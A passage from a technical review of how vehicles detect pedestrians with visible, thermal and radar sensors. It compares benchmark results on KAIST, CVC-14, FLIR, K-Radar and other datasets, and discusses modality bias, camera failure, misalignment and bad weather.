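The rows appear to use the same test labels, because Wang's paper gives the same overall scores as Kanu-Asiegbu's for three detectors, including AR-CNN and MLPD, and the same overall score as Yang's for a fourth. The newest result, 5.5% for a 2024 detector called INSANet, is not the lowest. It is listed on OpenCodePapers' *multispectral object detection on kaist*, an online leaderboard, but the entry does not specify which labels were used.

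The detectors were trained on different labels, and much of the apparent progress after 2018 came from better labels. Li and colleagues' 2018 detector scored about 7.5% after they retrained it on their corrected labels. Strip-Fusion, trained on the same corrected labels more than seven years later, scored 7.4%. Judging by the error reductions that Li and colleagues report, their detector missed about 8% by day and 6% at night, so Strip-Fusion is better at night but slightly worse by day.

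Progress has been clearer when the test includes the small and heavily hidden people whom the "reasonable" setting leaves out. On that test, AR-CNN scored 35%, MS-DETR 21% and WCCNet 19%.

Since 2019, the fused detectors in the table have all scored better at night than by day, even though pedestrians are in more danger in the dark. The thermal camera explains most of this, because people stand out more against a cool background. Wang and colleagues also trained versions of their detector with only one camera:

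| Input | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Visible only | 15.7% | 36.6% |
| Thermal only | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Both | 8.6% | 4.7% |

The night score of 4.7% therefore does not apply to a car with only an ordinary camera. The benefit of adding the visible image at night also varies between designs. In Yang and colleagues' basic fusion network, adding that image lowered the night-time miss rate only from 12.6% to 12.5%.

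Li and colleagues also compared detectors with people. They asked annotators to mark every pedestrian in the test pairs, shown in random order so that nobody could use the preceding frames. At about 0.02 false positives per image, the leading detectors of 2018 missed eight times as many pedestrians as the annotators did. Most of the people those detectors missed were thus visible in the images. The annotators also had knowledge the detectors lacked, which let them easily tell a statue from a person.

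### CVC-14, FLIR and LLVIP

CVC-14 pairs thermal images with greyscale ones, at ten images a second. Its test set has 690 pairs from daytime and 727 from night, which makes it smaller than KAIST's overall, but with almost as many night images. Detectors do much worse on CVC-14 than on KAIST. Strip-Fusion's best version had a miss rate of 16.3% overall, 19.3% by day and 11.7% at night. For people under 45 pixels tall, the rate was 61%.

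Part of the difference comes from the labels. The two cameras are poorly aligned, so annotators labelled each image separately, and Cao, Guan and colleagues note that some people have a box in only one of the two. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues scored detectors against the visible-image labels alone, to match earlier work. Detecting a person who has a box only in the thermal image therefore counts as a false positive, and missing them carries no penalty. This rule penalises detectors for finding people whom the visible camera cannot see, and it may help explain why a detector using only thermal images missed 81% of people on this test.

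FLIR's driving set is the only one of the four with separate published scores for bicycles. Its images come from moving vehicles, and annotators labelled only the thermal ones. Researchers usually remove the misaligned image pairs, which leaves 4,129 for training and 1,013 for testing. WCCNet reached an average precision of 84% for people, 90% for cars and 58% for bicycles. A much smaller version of the network lost only four points on people but 14 on bicycles. Bicycle frames are thin and close to air temperature, so detecting them probably requires more detail than a small network retains. A bicycle score is only a rough guide to how well a detector finds cyclists, because a rider is warm and much larger than the frame. Chen and colleagues reported 70% for bicycles, but on badly aligned pairs, so their score is not comparable with WCCNet's.

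LLVIP is a dataset of paired visible and infrared images made for low light. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Pedestrian Detection On Llvip*, lists average precisions from 56% to 73%, with MMPedestron the highest. These scores cannot be compared with KAIST miss rates, which are a different measure. The leaderboard gives each detector a single score for pedestrians, with no breakdown by distance or weather.

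None of these comparisons gives separate results for fog, snow or glare, so a detector that misses 6% of people on KAIST may do well in fog or fail completely. The distances are also uncertain outside KAIST. Papers on CVC-14 use the same 55-pixel limit, but with a different lens that height corresponds to a different distance. A newer test set, ROTX-MP, fills one gap by concentrating on people who are visible in the colour image but not in the thermal one.

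### From a miss rate to a danger on the road

Small differences between KAIST scores mean little. If the 1,356 labelled pedestrians were independent, chance could move a miss rate of 7% by about 1.4 points in either direction. But the same person usually appears in several images, and a detector that misses someone once is likely to miss them again a second later. Counting about 360 different people instead gives a margin closer to 2.6 points. Comparing two detectors on the same images cancels some of this chance variation, but a lead of half a point is still weak evidence that one is better. The training and test images come from the same cameras on the same car, so the score does not measure how well the detector would perform with other equipment or in another country.

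A miss rate per image also doesn't show how many people a car would fail to see in time. Suppose 100 people each appear in four test images, and a detector misses 28 of the 400 boxes. Its miss rate is 7% whether it missed 28 people once each or seven people in all four images. In the first case, a tracker could probably fill in the missed detections, but in the second, a car would have no chance to brake for any of the seven.

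The benchmark also gives everyone above the size limit equal weight, whether or not they are in danger. Most pedestrians in KAIST appear on the right side of the image because the car drives on the right, close to the pavement. Many of them were probably never in the car's path. A detector could therefore do badly on the few people who step into the road with little effect on its overall miss rate.

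## Why can a fused detector miss a person whom one sensor shows clearly?

Nearly everyone labelled in the KAIST, CVC-14 and FLIR datasets shows up in the thermal image. By day people usually appear in both the visible and thermal images, and at night often in the thermal one alone. A detector trained on such pairs can learn that no thermal signal means no person, and so miss someone whom the visible camera shows clearly. This is a case of modality bias, in which a detector learns to rely on one sensor because that sensor was more informative in the training data.

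Training tends to make a fused detector rely on one sensor. For a labelled person whom the network scores at p, the usual penalty is −log p, and the resulting correction to the network is proportional to 1 − p. If the thermal features alone bring the score to 0.95, the correction is 0.05, a tenth of what it would be at a score of 0.5. The visible branch then learns little, even from daytime images where it could find the person alone. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) cites earlier work on this problem, under the names "mono-modality insufficient learning" and "fusion degradation".

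### People who appear only in the visible image

*Causal Mode Multiplexer* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) introduces ROTX-MP, a set of 1,000 image pairs that break the usual pattern, to test for the shortcut. In 737 pairs, people stand behind window glass, which blocks thermal radiation. The other 263 include people in firefighting gear or other heat-insulating clothes. Eight volunteers posed on streets and indoors, up to 15 m from a camera on a tripod.

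The table shows average precision on ROTX-MP for detectors trained on the usual datasets.

| Detector | Trained on KAIST | Trained on CVC-14 | Trained on FLIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway fusion | 37% | 9% | 13% |
| CFT, a fusion transformer | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| MBNet | 19% | – | – |
| Kim's base detector | 22% | 13% | 12% |
| Base detector with the causal correction | 70% | 35% | 57% |

The base detector scored 85% on FLIR's own test images but only 12% on images from a new camera and new scenes. Some of that drop must come from the change in camera and scenes, but Kim and colleagues do not report results for a detector using only the visible images, which would have shown how much. The corrected version learned from the same training images and scored far higher, so the visible images held plenty of information that the base detector did not use.

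A car does not need to brake for people behind a shop window. Closer equivalents on the road are a pedestrian in front of a sun-warmed wall, or a thermal camera with slush over its lens. ROTX-MP contains neither case, so its scores are evidence of the bias but do not show how often it would matter in traffic.

### Subtracting the thermal shortcut

The causal correction starts with three scores for each candidate box: s_V from the visible features, s_T from the thermal features and s_M from the fused ones. The network computes one set for "person" and another for "background", and combines each set as

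S = log(s_M · s_V · s_T)

It then estimates what the thermal image contributes directly, by replacing the other two scores with neutral stand-ins m\* and v\*:

S_T = log(m\* · v\* · s_T)

Finally, it checks whether the visible and thermal scores favour the same class. If they do, it uses S. If they disagree, it subtracts the direct thermal contribution:

S − S_T = log(s_M · s_V) − log(m\* · v\*)

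The thermal score cancels out, so the thermal image can affect the result only through the fused score. Suppose the visible, fused and thermal scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05 for "person", and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.95 for "background". Multiplying all three gives 0.027 for "person" and 0.038 for "background", so the detector misses the person. Without the thermal score, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, so the detector finds the person.

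The cameras also give conflicting results at night, but the thermal camera is usually right then, so cancelling its score could discard the best evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore apply the correction during training as well, which trains the network to keep the thermal evidence in the fused score. Their comparison of variants, all trained on KAIST, shows that applying the correction during training makes a difference.

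| Correction | ROTX-MP average precision | KAIST miss rate at night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 5% |
| Every box, in testing only | 57% | 28% |
| Every box, in training and testing | 56% | 9% |
| Only where the cameras disagree, in training and testing | 70% | 6% |

The final version performs slightly worse in some cases. On CVC-14, its daytime miss rate rose from 24% to 28%, although its overall miss rate fell slightly.

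The simplest remedy would be to add training images of people who appear only in the visible-light image. Kim and colleagues left these out on purpose to test whether a network could overcome biased data, but a carmaker has no such reason to do so. Later papers, such as Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues', quote the method's scores on KAIST and CVC-14 but don't test it on ROTX-MP, so the large gain on ROTX-MP still seems to rest on one group's results.

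### When one camera goes blank

When a thermal camera is broken, covered or saturated, the detector can find people only in the visible-light image. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, simulated this on KAIST by removing all contrast from one of the two images. The table gives log-average miss rates by day and at night. The last two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who trained detectors for one camera only.

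| Detector | Both images | Thermal blank | Visible blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPFM (fused) | 7% / 6% | 31% / 81% | 21% / 11% |
| YOLOX-RGBT (fused) | 19% / 9% | 54% / 90% | 30% / 11% |
| Visible only | – | 16% / 37% | – |
| Thermal only | – | – | 22% / 9% |

With a blank thermal image, the fused detector CPFM missed about twice as many people by day as a detector that used only visible images, even though CPFM's visible images were intact. The ratio is rough because the two networks differ. CPFM probably processes a uniform grey thermal image as a scene without warm objects, which in training meant a scene without people, rather than as missing data.

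Partial losses did much less harm. In another of Tian and colleagues' detectors, halving the thermal contrast raised the overall miss rate only from 13.5% to 14.3%, while removing all of it raised the rate to 71%. Noise in the thermal images was more serious. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels, YOLOX-RGBT's night-time miss rate rose from 9% to 24%. The same noise in the visible images raised it only to 10%.

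Blurring one sensor's image can have little effect on a fused detector. In *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), blurring either image changed three of four detection scores by little more than a point, but blurring the thermal image lowered the fourth from 88% to 83%. The targets were drones rather than people, though, and a blurred image still contains a blob in the right place.

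None of these experiments covers a frozen camera, which is a harder case. Its picture stays sharp and full of contrast but shows the road as it was when the camera froze. After one second at 60 km/h, the vehicle is 17 m past the point where the picture was taken, and a single frame isn't enough to detect the error.

### Training with a failing sensor

The usual defence is to make cameras fail during training. In Tian and colleagues' version, the program damages one image in about 30% of the pairs:

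x_damaged = c·x + b

Here x is a pixel's brightness, c is a random contrast factor between 0 and 0.7, and b is a random offset that makes the image too dark or too bright. The labels stay the same, so the network has to find the people in the other image.

On its own, this had mixed results. The table again shows KAIST miss rates by day and at night.

| Training | Both images | Thermal blank | Visible blank |
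|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% / 9% | 54% / 90% | 30% / 11% |
| Damaged images | 23% / 8% | 40% / 57% | 40% / 9% |
| Camera weighting | 17% / 7% | 61% / 93% | 38% / 12% |
| Camera weighting and averaged copy | 11% / 5% | 44% / 83% | 21% / 7% |
| All three | 11% / 5% | 25% / 45% | 22% / 6% |

A camera-weighting module estimates each image's quality at every position. When trained without damaged images, the module made a blank camera more harmful to detection, presumably because the training data contained no blank images. More generally, a network that learns to weight its sensors differently by day and night may still fail when a camera stops working.

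The averaged copy is a second network of the same design. It sees the intact pair while the first sees the damaged one, and a penalty on the difference between their outputs teaches the first to respond to both in the same way. The second network changes only by slow averaging:

w_copy ← 0.999·w_copy + 0.001·w_trained

The car would use this copy. Averaging accounts for most of the gain on intact images, but only training on damaged images made losing the thermal camera much less harmful. The full method roughly matches Wang and colleagues' thermal-only detector when the visible image is blank, but it still misses more people than their visible-only detector, by day and at night, when the thermal image is blank.

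Bie and colleagues designed their detector to work even when a camera is missing. Its router switches off the absent camera, and it uses one shared set of filters for visible, near-infrared and thermal images, so it accepts any combination of them. They trained and tested it on 8,281 aligned image triplets, which they collected from cameras on the ground and on a drone, in three seasons and between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. The table shows average precision for all seven combinations of inputs, under two standards for how closely a predicted box must overlap the hand-drawn one.

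| Input | Overlap of at least 0.5 | Overlap of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 77% | 22% |
| Near-infrared | 73% | 20% |
| Thermal | 93% | 52% |
| Visible and near-infrared | 92% | 50% |
| Near-infrared and thermal | 97% | 65% |
| Visible and thermal | 96% | 66% |
| All three | 97% | 68% |

Every added camera helped, and removing the thermal one from the set of three lowered the score by only about five points at the looser standard, probably because the near-infrared camera works at night with a lamp. The results are encouraging but don't carry over directly to cars. The ground-level images imitate a vehicle's view, but they come from a pan-tilt-zoom camera rather than from driving. Every image also contains at least one person, so the test can't measure false alarms in empty scenes. The single-camera results may also come from separately trained networks. The router learns to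 detect whether an image is available, which is easier than detecting whether glare has ruined part of it.

*Admoab-DETR* (2026) lists other approaches to the problem, including training on patches mixed from both cameras and routing each input through different parts of the network. Its own method uses distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's internal features. This adds no computation once the detector is in use.

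### What a shift of a few pixels costs

A fused detector can also miss a person when both cameras work but their images do not line up. Zhang and colleagues kept the thermal image fixed and moved the visible one sideways. With no shift, a halfway-fusion detector had a miss rate of 15.2%. A shift of 1 pixel raised it by 0.2 percentage points, 4 pixels by 2.4 and 6 pixels by 6.3, to 21.5%, so the miss rate rose faster than the shift. Averaged over shifts of up to 10 pixels either way, the miss rate was 23% for sideways shifts and 18% for vertical ones. People are narrower than they are tall, so a sideways shift separates the two outlines sooner.

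For the same reason, a fixed shift harms the detection of distant people most. The table is calculated for KAIST's lens, an adult 1.7 m tall, and a box 0.4 times as wide as it is high. The last column shows how much the person's two boxes overlap after a sideways shift of 6 pixels.

| Distance | Size in the image | Overlap after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 48 × 120 pixels | 0.78 |
| 22 m | 22 × 55 pixels | 0.57 |
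| 41 m | 12 × 30 pixels | 0.33 |

At 41 m the two boxes would overlap too little to count as the same person under the usual 0.5 threshold. A fused detector would combine the person's thermal features largely with visible features of the background. Zhang and colleagues tested only people at least 55 pixels tall, so their figures probably understate the harm to detection at longer range.

Mounting the cameras apart shifts their images relative to each other, but this shift shrinks with distance, just as the person's image does. Rotating a camera is worse because the shift stays the same at any distance. Half a degree of rotation moves everything in KAIST's images by about 6 pixels.

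Timing errors can have either effect. If one camera fires 50 milliseconds late, a pedestrian walking across the road at 1.5 m/s has moved 7.5 cm, which is perhaps 15% of their width at any distance. But if the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, as it might at a junction, the whole scene moves by 1 degree, or about 13 pixels, which is more than the width of the person at 41 m. These figures are calculated, because the shift experiments did not include a delay.

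Results from CVC-14, where the cameras are poorly aligned, are consistent with this. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues' detector missed 10% of nearby people (over 115 pixels tall) and 61% of distant people (under 45 pixels). MS-DETR missed 11% and 56%. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues suggest that MS-DETR's deformable attention aligns small figures better.

When the images are badly misaligned, the network may combine data from two different people. In *Revisiting Misalignment in Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2024), a baseline mismatched 82% of the people it should have paired in difficult image pairs from the FLIR dataset. Matching people by appearance and relative position, with language models debating the answer, cut the mismatch rate to 9% and raised average precision from 62% to 75%.

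### Is fusion ever worse than its best sensor?

In good designs, adding a second camera doesn't hurt detection while both cameras are working, as developers often assume. On KAIST, Wang and colleagues' fused detector and Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues' fused detector each beat both of their single-camera versions, by day and at night.

A fairer test is to build every version from the same detector. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion*, using DINO, a transformer-based detector, and measuring mean average precision on FLIR's street images.

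| Design | Both images | Thermal blank | Visible blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for the remaining camera alone | – | 69% | 79% |
| Fusing pixels | 77% | 40% | 66% |
| Fusing features | 79% | 18% | 71% |
| Fusing boxes | 79% | 69% | 79% |
| Query fusion | 83% | 68% | 79% |

The detector that fused pixels did worse than the thermal camera alone, even when both cameras worked. The detector that fused features did half a point better than thermal alone, but when the thermal image was blank, it did 51 points worse than an ordinary visible-camera detector. A fused detector can therefore do worse than a single camera whether or not both cameras work, and the shortfall was much larger when one was lost.

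Fusing boxes avoids the collapse because each detector works only on its own image. Chen and colleagues give the same reason for the strength of their Bayesian rule, which keeps a box that only one camera produces. Strip-Fusion's filter, by contrast, discards unmatched boxes. Feng (2026) notes in *InfraNet* that fusing boxes often does worse than fusing features when both cameras are reliable, and that running two detectors doubles the computation.

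Tian and colleagues designed query fusion to get both benefits. Each camera has a complete detector that keeps a list of queries. Each query is a vector that describes one possible object and comes with a box and a score. After each refinement step, the program pools the two lists and keeps the highest-scoring queries. A small adapter translates them from one camera's features to the other's, and each detector refines the shared list using its own image. A blank camera produces low-scoring queries, which drop out. With one camera blank, query fusion scored within a point of the remaining camera's own detector on FLIR. On M3FD it fell 2 to 3 points short, although the paper lists identical scores for the two single-camera detectors there, which may be a copying error.

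Ranking by score cannot exclude a camera that is confidently wrong, such as a thermal camera that shows a false obstacle because of a nearby heat source. It also gives no guarantee. A stricter fallback would run a visible, a thermal and a fused detector side by side and keep every box that any of them finds. With fixed thresholds, the miss rate M and the number of false positives FP then satisfy

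M ≤ min(M_V, M_T, M_F)

FP ≤ FP_V + FP_T + FP_F

where V, T and F stand for the visible, thermal and fused detectors. The combination misses a person only if all three do, so its miss rate can't be higher than that of the best one. But if each produces 0.1 false positives per image, the total may reach 0.3. Raising the thresholds to bring it back to 0.1 also brings back some of the misses.

When one sensor fails, even a detector that falls back perfectly on the other can only do as well as that sensor alone. If the thermal camera fails at night, only the visible camera is left, and Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues' visible-only detector missed 31% of people in KAIST's night images.

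## What does radar add in fog, snow and darkness?

Radar needs neither light nor a difference in temperature, so it can detect a person on a dark road when a thermal camera fails to. In Tempe, radar was the first sensor to detect the woman, but the software classified her as a vehicle. Radar often detects an object but gives little evidence of what it is.

### Distance, speed and angle from an echo

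Car radars transmit at 76 to 81 GHz, with waves about 4 mm long. An echo from an object at distance d returns after a delay of

τ = 2d/c

where c is the speed of light. At 50 m the delay is a third of a microsecond. Most car radars measure it indirectly, with a method that engineers call frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW). The radar transmits a tone of steadily rising frequency and compares the echo with the tone it is sending at that moment. The longer the echo has travelled, the larger the difference in frequency. If the tone rises by 300 MHz in 30 microseconds, an object at 50 m produces a difference of 3.3 MHz. Two objects show up separately if their distances differ by at least c/(2B), where B is the width of the sweep. For 300 MHz that is 0.5 m.

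Movement towards or away from the radar also changes the frequency of the echo. This Doppler shift is

f_D = 2v/λ

where v is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. A person walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s adds about 770 Hz to the shift caused by the car's own movement. Movement across the line of sight adds nothing.

For direction, the radar compares the echo at several antennas side by side. A wave that arrives at an angle θ reaches one antenna slightly before the next, which produces a phase difference of

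φ = 2π·s·sin θ/λ

where s is the distance between the antennas. The smallest angle the radar can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the array. A resolution of 1° therefore requires an array about 22 cm wide, or more than 100 antennas at the usual spacing of half a wavelength. Engineers reduce the number by using several transmitters, because each pair of transmitter and receiver acts as one antenna. Three transmitters and four receivers give the equivalent of 12 antennas. Gao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Perception Through 2D-MIMO FMCW Automotive Radar Under Adverse Weather*, used an array of this type to record objects in snow and fog.

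### Weather in the air and on the cover

Fog droplets are far smaller than the radar's wavelength, and *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports little or no effect from fog or dust. Raindrops and wet snowflakes are millimetres across, so they absorb and scatter more of the signal.

Rain and snow weaken a radar signal only modestly at the distances that matter for braking. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* gives a loss at 77 GHz of about 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain and about 6 in heavy snow, with higher values for wet snow. The waves travel 100 m to reach a person 50 m away and return, so heavy rain removes 1 decibel, or about 21% of the power, and heavy snow removes about 13%. A lidar, at 35 decibels per kilometre, would lose 55% in the same rain. A radar echo weakens with the fourth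 power of distance, so a person barely detectable at 50 m in dry air would have to be about 3 m closer in the rain.

In measurements from *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), radar detected an approaching car well in all the weather conditions tested, but it also picked up echoes from raindrops, many more in heavy rain.

Water on a radar's plastic cover can be a bigger problem than water in the air. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* notes that a film of water can bend the beam, while a layer of ice has no effect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), however, lists snow and ice on the cover as a fault that weakens the signal. Both can be true, because liquid water absorbs radar waves strongly and ice hardly does. Wet or melting snow is therefore probably worse than a frozen crust.

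*K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022), one of the main datasets for radar in bad weather, contains 35,000 frames from South Korea with matching camera and lidar data. After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, the car's front camera, lidar and radar were covered in snow. The camera and lidar lost most of their view ahead, but the radar still detected vehicles. Average precision for sedans fell from 50% in normal weather to 45% in heavy snow with radar, and from 52% to 30% with lidar.

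### Why people are hard to find by radar

People reflect radar waves much more weakly than cars do. Suppose a person returns a hundredth as much power as a car at the same distance. Because of the fourth-power law, a radar that can detect the car up to 200 m away can detect the person only up to about 63 m away.

Angular resolution is the next difficulty. The table shows the width that one resolution step covers for K-Radar's 1° sensor and for a small radar with the equivalent of 12 antennas, which resolves about 10°. The last column gives the width covered by one pixel of the earlier example camera, whose 640-pixel-wide image spans 50°.

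| Distance | Radar, 1° | Radar, 10° | One camera pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.35 m | 3.5 m | 3 cm |
| 50 m | 0.87 m | 8.7 m | 7 cm |
| 80 m | 1.4 m | 14 m | 11 cm |

A person is about half a metre wide. At 50 m, even the sharper radar can merge someone standing beside a parked van with the van, unless the two differ in speed or their distances from the radar differ by about half a metre. The small radar cannot show which of two lanes the person is in.

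The software then discards most of what the radar measured. To separate objects from noise and background echoes (clutter), it usually keeps a cell only if its power is well above the average of the surrounding cells. A parked car raises that average, so a pedestrian beside it can fall below the threshold. This filtering leaves a sparse set of points, often only a few per person. Paek and colleagues cite results from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, where the best lidar detector reached a mean average precision of 69.7% and the best detector using only radar points reached 4.9%.

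Stationary objects are another problem, because a radar that cannot measure height may confuse a manhole cover or a bridge with an obstacle in the lane. To avoid false braking, developers have often made such systems ignore echoes from objects that appear stationary relative to the road. This also removes a person standing still, and it can remove one who is crossing. Someone who walks straight across the road at 1.5 m/s, 5° to the side of the car's heading, approaches the radar at only 0.13 m/s after correction for the car's own speed. When the person is directly ahead, that speed is zero. K-Radar's sensor resolves steps of 0.06 m/s, so it can just separate the person from the background by speed in the first case but cannot in the second.

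### Height and moving limbs

Four-dimensional (4D) radar measures height as well as distance, horizontal angle and speed, so it can separate a bridge from a car beneath it. When Paek and colleagues trained similar detectors with and without the height data, average precision for sedans was 47% with it and 40% without. They did not report the same comparison for people.

K-Radar's full radar measurements fill about 12 terabytes, or roughly 340 megabytes per frame, compared with 0.4 terabytes for all its camera images. Paek and colleagues' detector therefore used only the strongest 10% of the cells and averaged out the speeds. This is reasonable for cars but could discard a person's faint echo.

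Radar's speed data can help distinguish people from other objects. The echo from a lamp post has a single speed, but the echo from someone walking contains a range of speeds, because each foot stops on the ground and then swings forward faster than the body. On a bicycle, the top of each wheel moves at twice the rider's speed and the bottom is momentarily at rest, while the pedals add a regular rise and fall in speed. This pattern of speeds, called the micro-Doppler signature, is weakest when a person crosses directly ahead, because the legs then move across the radar's line of sight.

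Palffy, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *CNN based Road User Detection using the 3D Radar Cube*, gave a network the raw measurements around each radar point, including these speeds, to find and classify moving pedestrians, cyclists and cars from one frame. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.56 for whole objects. That is a real gain, but the score is still low for a system that controls braking on its own.

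### Combining echoes with images

Most carmakers therefore pair radar with a camera, although Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021. The simplest way to combine the two is to project each radar point into the image. For a point X metres to the side, Y metres below the camera and Z metres ahead, the pixel position is

u = f·X/Z + u₀

v = f·Y/Z + v₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. A radar without height data gives no Y, so the software may draw each echo as a vertical stripe, and the network has to find out where along the stripe the object is.

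Many newer designs work in a bird's-eye view, a map of the road from above. Radar data fit this map naturally, but image features don't, because a single image does not directly measure distance. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026), in *DinoRADE*, start from the radar map, which has 256 steps in distance and 112 in angle. For each cell, their detector considers ten possible heights, calculates where each would appear in the image, and collects image features from around those positions. A gate then mixes the original radar features M_R with the version that includes the image, M_C:

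M = Γ·M_R + (1 − Γ)·M_C

The network computes a separate value of Γ, between 0 and 1, for each cell and feature. If snow covers the lens, Γ should approach 1, which leaves the radar features almost unchanged.

A third approach weights each sensor by how much information its data contain. For a small patch of the image, the entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i·log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels with brightness i. A uniformly white patch has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with four equally common brightness levels has 2 bits. Fog and glare flatten the image and lower its entropy, so the network can learn to rely on another sensor there. But entropy measures variety, not truth. Sensor noise in a dark image raises it, and a frozen picture keeps all of it.

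### Seeing Through Fog

The entropy method comes from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019), an early large study of sensor fusion in bad weather. The team drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. Their car carried a pair of visible-light cameras, a 77 GHz radar, two lidars, a thermal camera and a gated camera. A gated camera flashes near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light returns from a chosen distance, which excludes most of the light scattered by nearby fog.

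The team labelled every hundredth frame, which gave about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 m) and 4,000 in snow or rain. They trained the network only on the clear-weather frames. During training they switched off sensors at random and set their entropy to zero, so the network learned to work without them. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty.

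| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion weighted by entropy | 86% | 88% | 81% | 84% |
| Same fusion without entropy | 80% | 81% | 77% | 79% |
| Features joined just before the output | 78% | 79% | 68% | 75% |
| Visible camera only | 76% | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Lidar only | 57% | 55% | 25% | 52% |
| Radar only | 9% | 13% | 14% | 11% |

In dense fog, the simpler fusion method scored ten points lower than the visible camera alone, because it had learned to rely on the lidar in clear weather. Entropy weighting avoided this problem without any foggy training images.

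The results provide less evidence about radar. The radar reported at most 100 points per scan and was almost useless alone, and the main comparison has no version with only the radar removed. The radar's scores rose in fog because the foggy scenes had less traffic. The lighter traffic probably also explains why the visible camera did no worse in fog, since fog this thick would otherwise hide distant cars. The table also has no results for detecting people.

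### Results for pedestrians and cyclists

*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings to detect pedestrians. Its network was trained on 10,046 frames, more than the number of clear frames, so the training data included bad weather. The network relies more on lidar at short range and more on radar farther away. The table shows average precision for pedestrians with and without radar.

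| Sensors | Day, 30–50 m | Day, 50–80 m | Night, 30–50 m | Night, 50–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible camera and lidar | 67% | 29% | 61% | 21% |
| The same with radar | 69% | 35% | 66% | 21% |
| Visible camera, gated camera and lidar | 67% | 29% | 64% | 22% |
| The same with radar | 70% | 36% | 67% | 27% |

Radar helped most with distant pedestrians by day. At night, beyond 50 m, adding radar to the visible camera and lidar did not improve detection, but it raised it by almost five points when the car also had a gated camera. This is likely because the system needs a usable image to confirm that a radar echo comes from a person.

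With some further changes, the full system reached 34% for pedestrians 50 to 80 m away in fog, compared with 17% for the best detector using only a visible camera and lidar. The radar, the gated camera and a better network together produced this gain. The scoring is lenient, because a predicted box needs an overlap of only 0.1 with the true one. For a person 0.6 m wide, the box can be almost half a metre off to one side and still count. All versions include lidar, which few ordinary cars have.

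The K-Radar dataset was recorded with equipment closer to that of an ordinary car. Most studies that use it report results only for vehicles, but Leitgeb and colleagues give separate scores for pedestrians and bicycles. The table compares their detector with their own radar-only detector, *RADE-Net* (2026), and with DPFT, an older fusion design that they retrained for several classes.

| Detector | Sensors | Sedans | Pedestrians | Bicycles |
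|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADE-Net | Radar | 57% | 5% | 1% |
| DPFT | Radar and camera | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| DinoRADE | Radar and camera | 71% | 33% | 22% |

Even with full 4D measurements, the radar-only detector found almost no people. The camera probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the team also changed the training to suit small objects, and they tested how removing the camera affected detection only for sedans.

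Pedestrian scores varied widely with the weather: 51% in fog, 30% in sleet, 1% in normal weather and 0% in rain. The high score in fog does not mean that fog makes people easier to detect, because pedestrians made up 24% of the labelled objects in the foggy training data, but only 1.6% in normal weather and none in rain. K-Radar has just six foggy recordings with people or vehicles in them, all made by day on mountain roads or beside the road, so the 51% is encouraging only for simple scenes in daytime fog. There are no results for pedestrians in light or heavy snow, or for cyclists in anything but normal weather, because the test set contains none.

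The camera can also make detection worse. Leitgeb and colleagues estimate that weather partly or fully blocks the camera in about half of K-Radar's frames. On an older set of labels, RADE-Net, which uses no camera, scored 82% for sedans in fog and 69% in sleet, while DinoRADE, which uses one, scored 70% and 58%. The networks differ in other ways too, but the gate evidently does not guarantee protection against the effects of a blocked camera. DinoRADE also takes 190 milliseconds to process each frame, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.2 m, although the team has not optimised it for speed. Several team members work for Infineon, which makes radar chips.

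View-of-Delft, a Dutch dataset with 8,700 frames, has more pedestrians and cyclists but was recorded on clear days. *SD4R* (2026), which uses radar alone, reports its largest improvements on this dataset for pedestrians, whose radar echoes it describes as few and inconsistent. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a foggy version of the dataset was made by adding simulated fog to the lidar data and leaving the radar data unchanged. Good radar results on that version therefore rest on the assumption that fog has no effect on radar and cannot confirm it.

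Combining radar with cameras can help detect pedestrians at night, but it can also produce false detections. In one night scene from *REOcc* (2025), a system with radar and cameras found pedestrians who were barely visible in the images, though the researchers selected this example. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), rain hardly affected the radar, but the radar had trouble tracking pedestrians and groups. In one frame, a false echo led the combined system to report a person who was not there.

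### Radar with a thermal camera

Radar and thermal cameras should complement each other well in the dark. Radar measures distance and speed but shows little of an object's shape, while a thermal image shows the shape of a warm body but not its distance. *ThermRad* (Yan and Wang, 2023) combines a 4D radar with a thermal camera. Its network projects each occupied radar cell into the thermal image and joins the radar and thermal features at four stages. The table gives average precision, including the best radar-only and lidar-only detector for each column.

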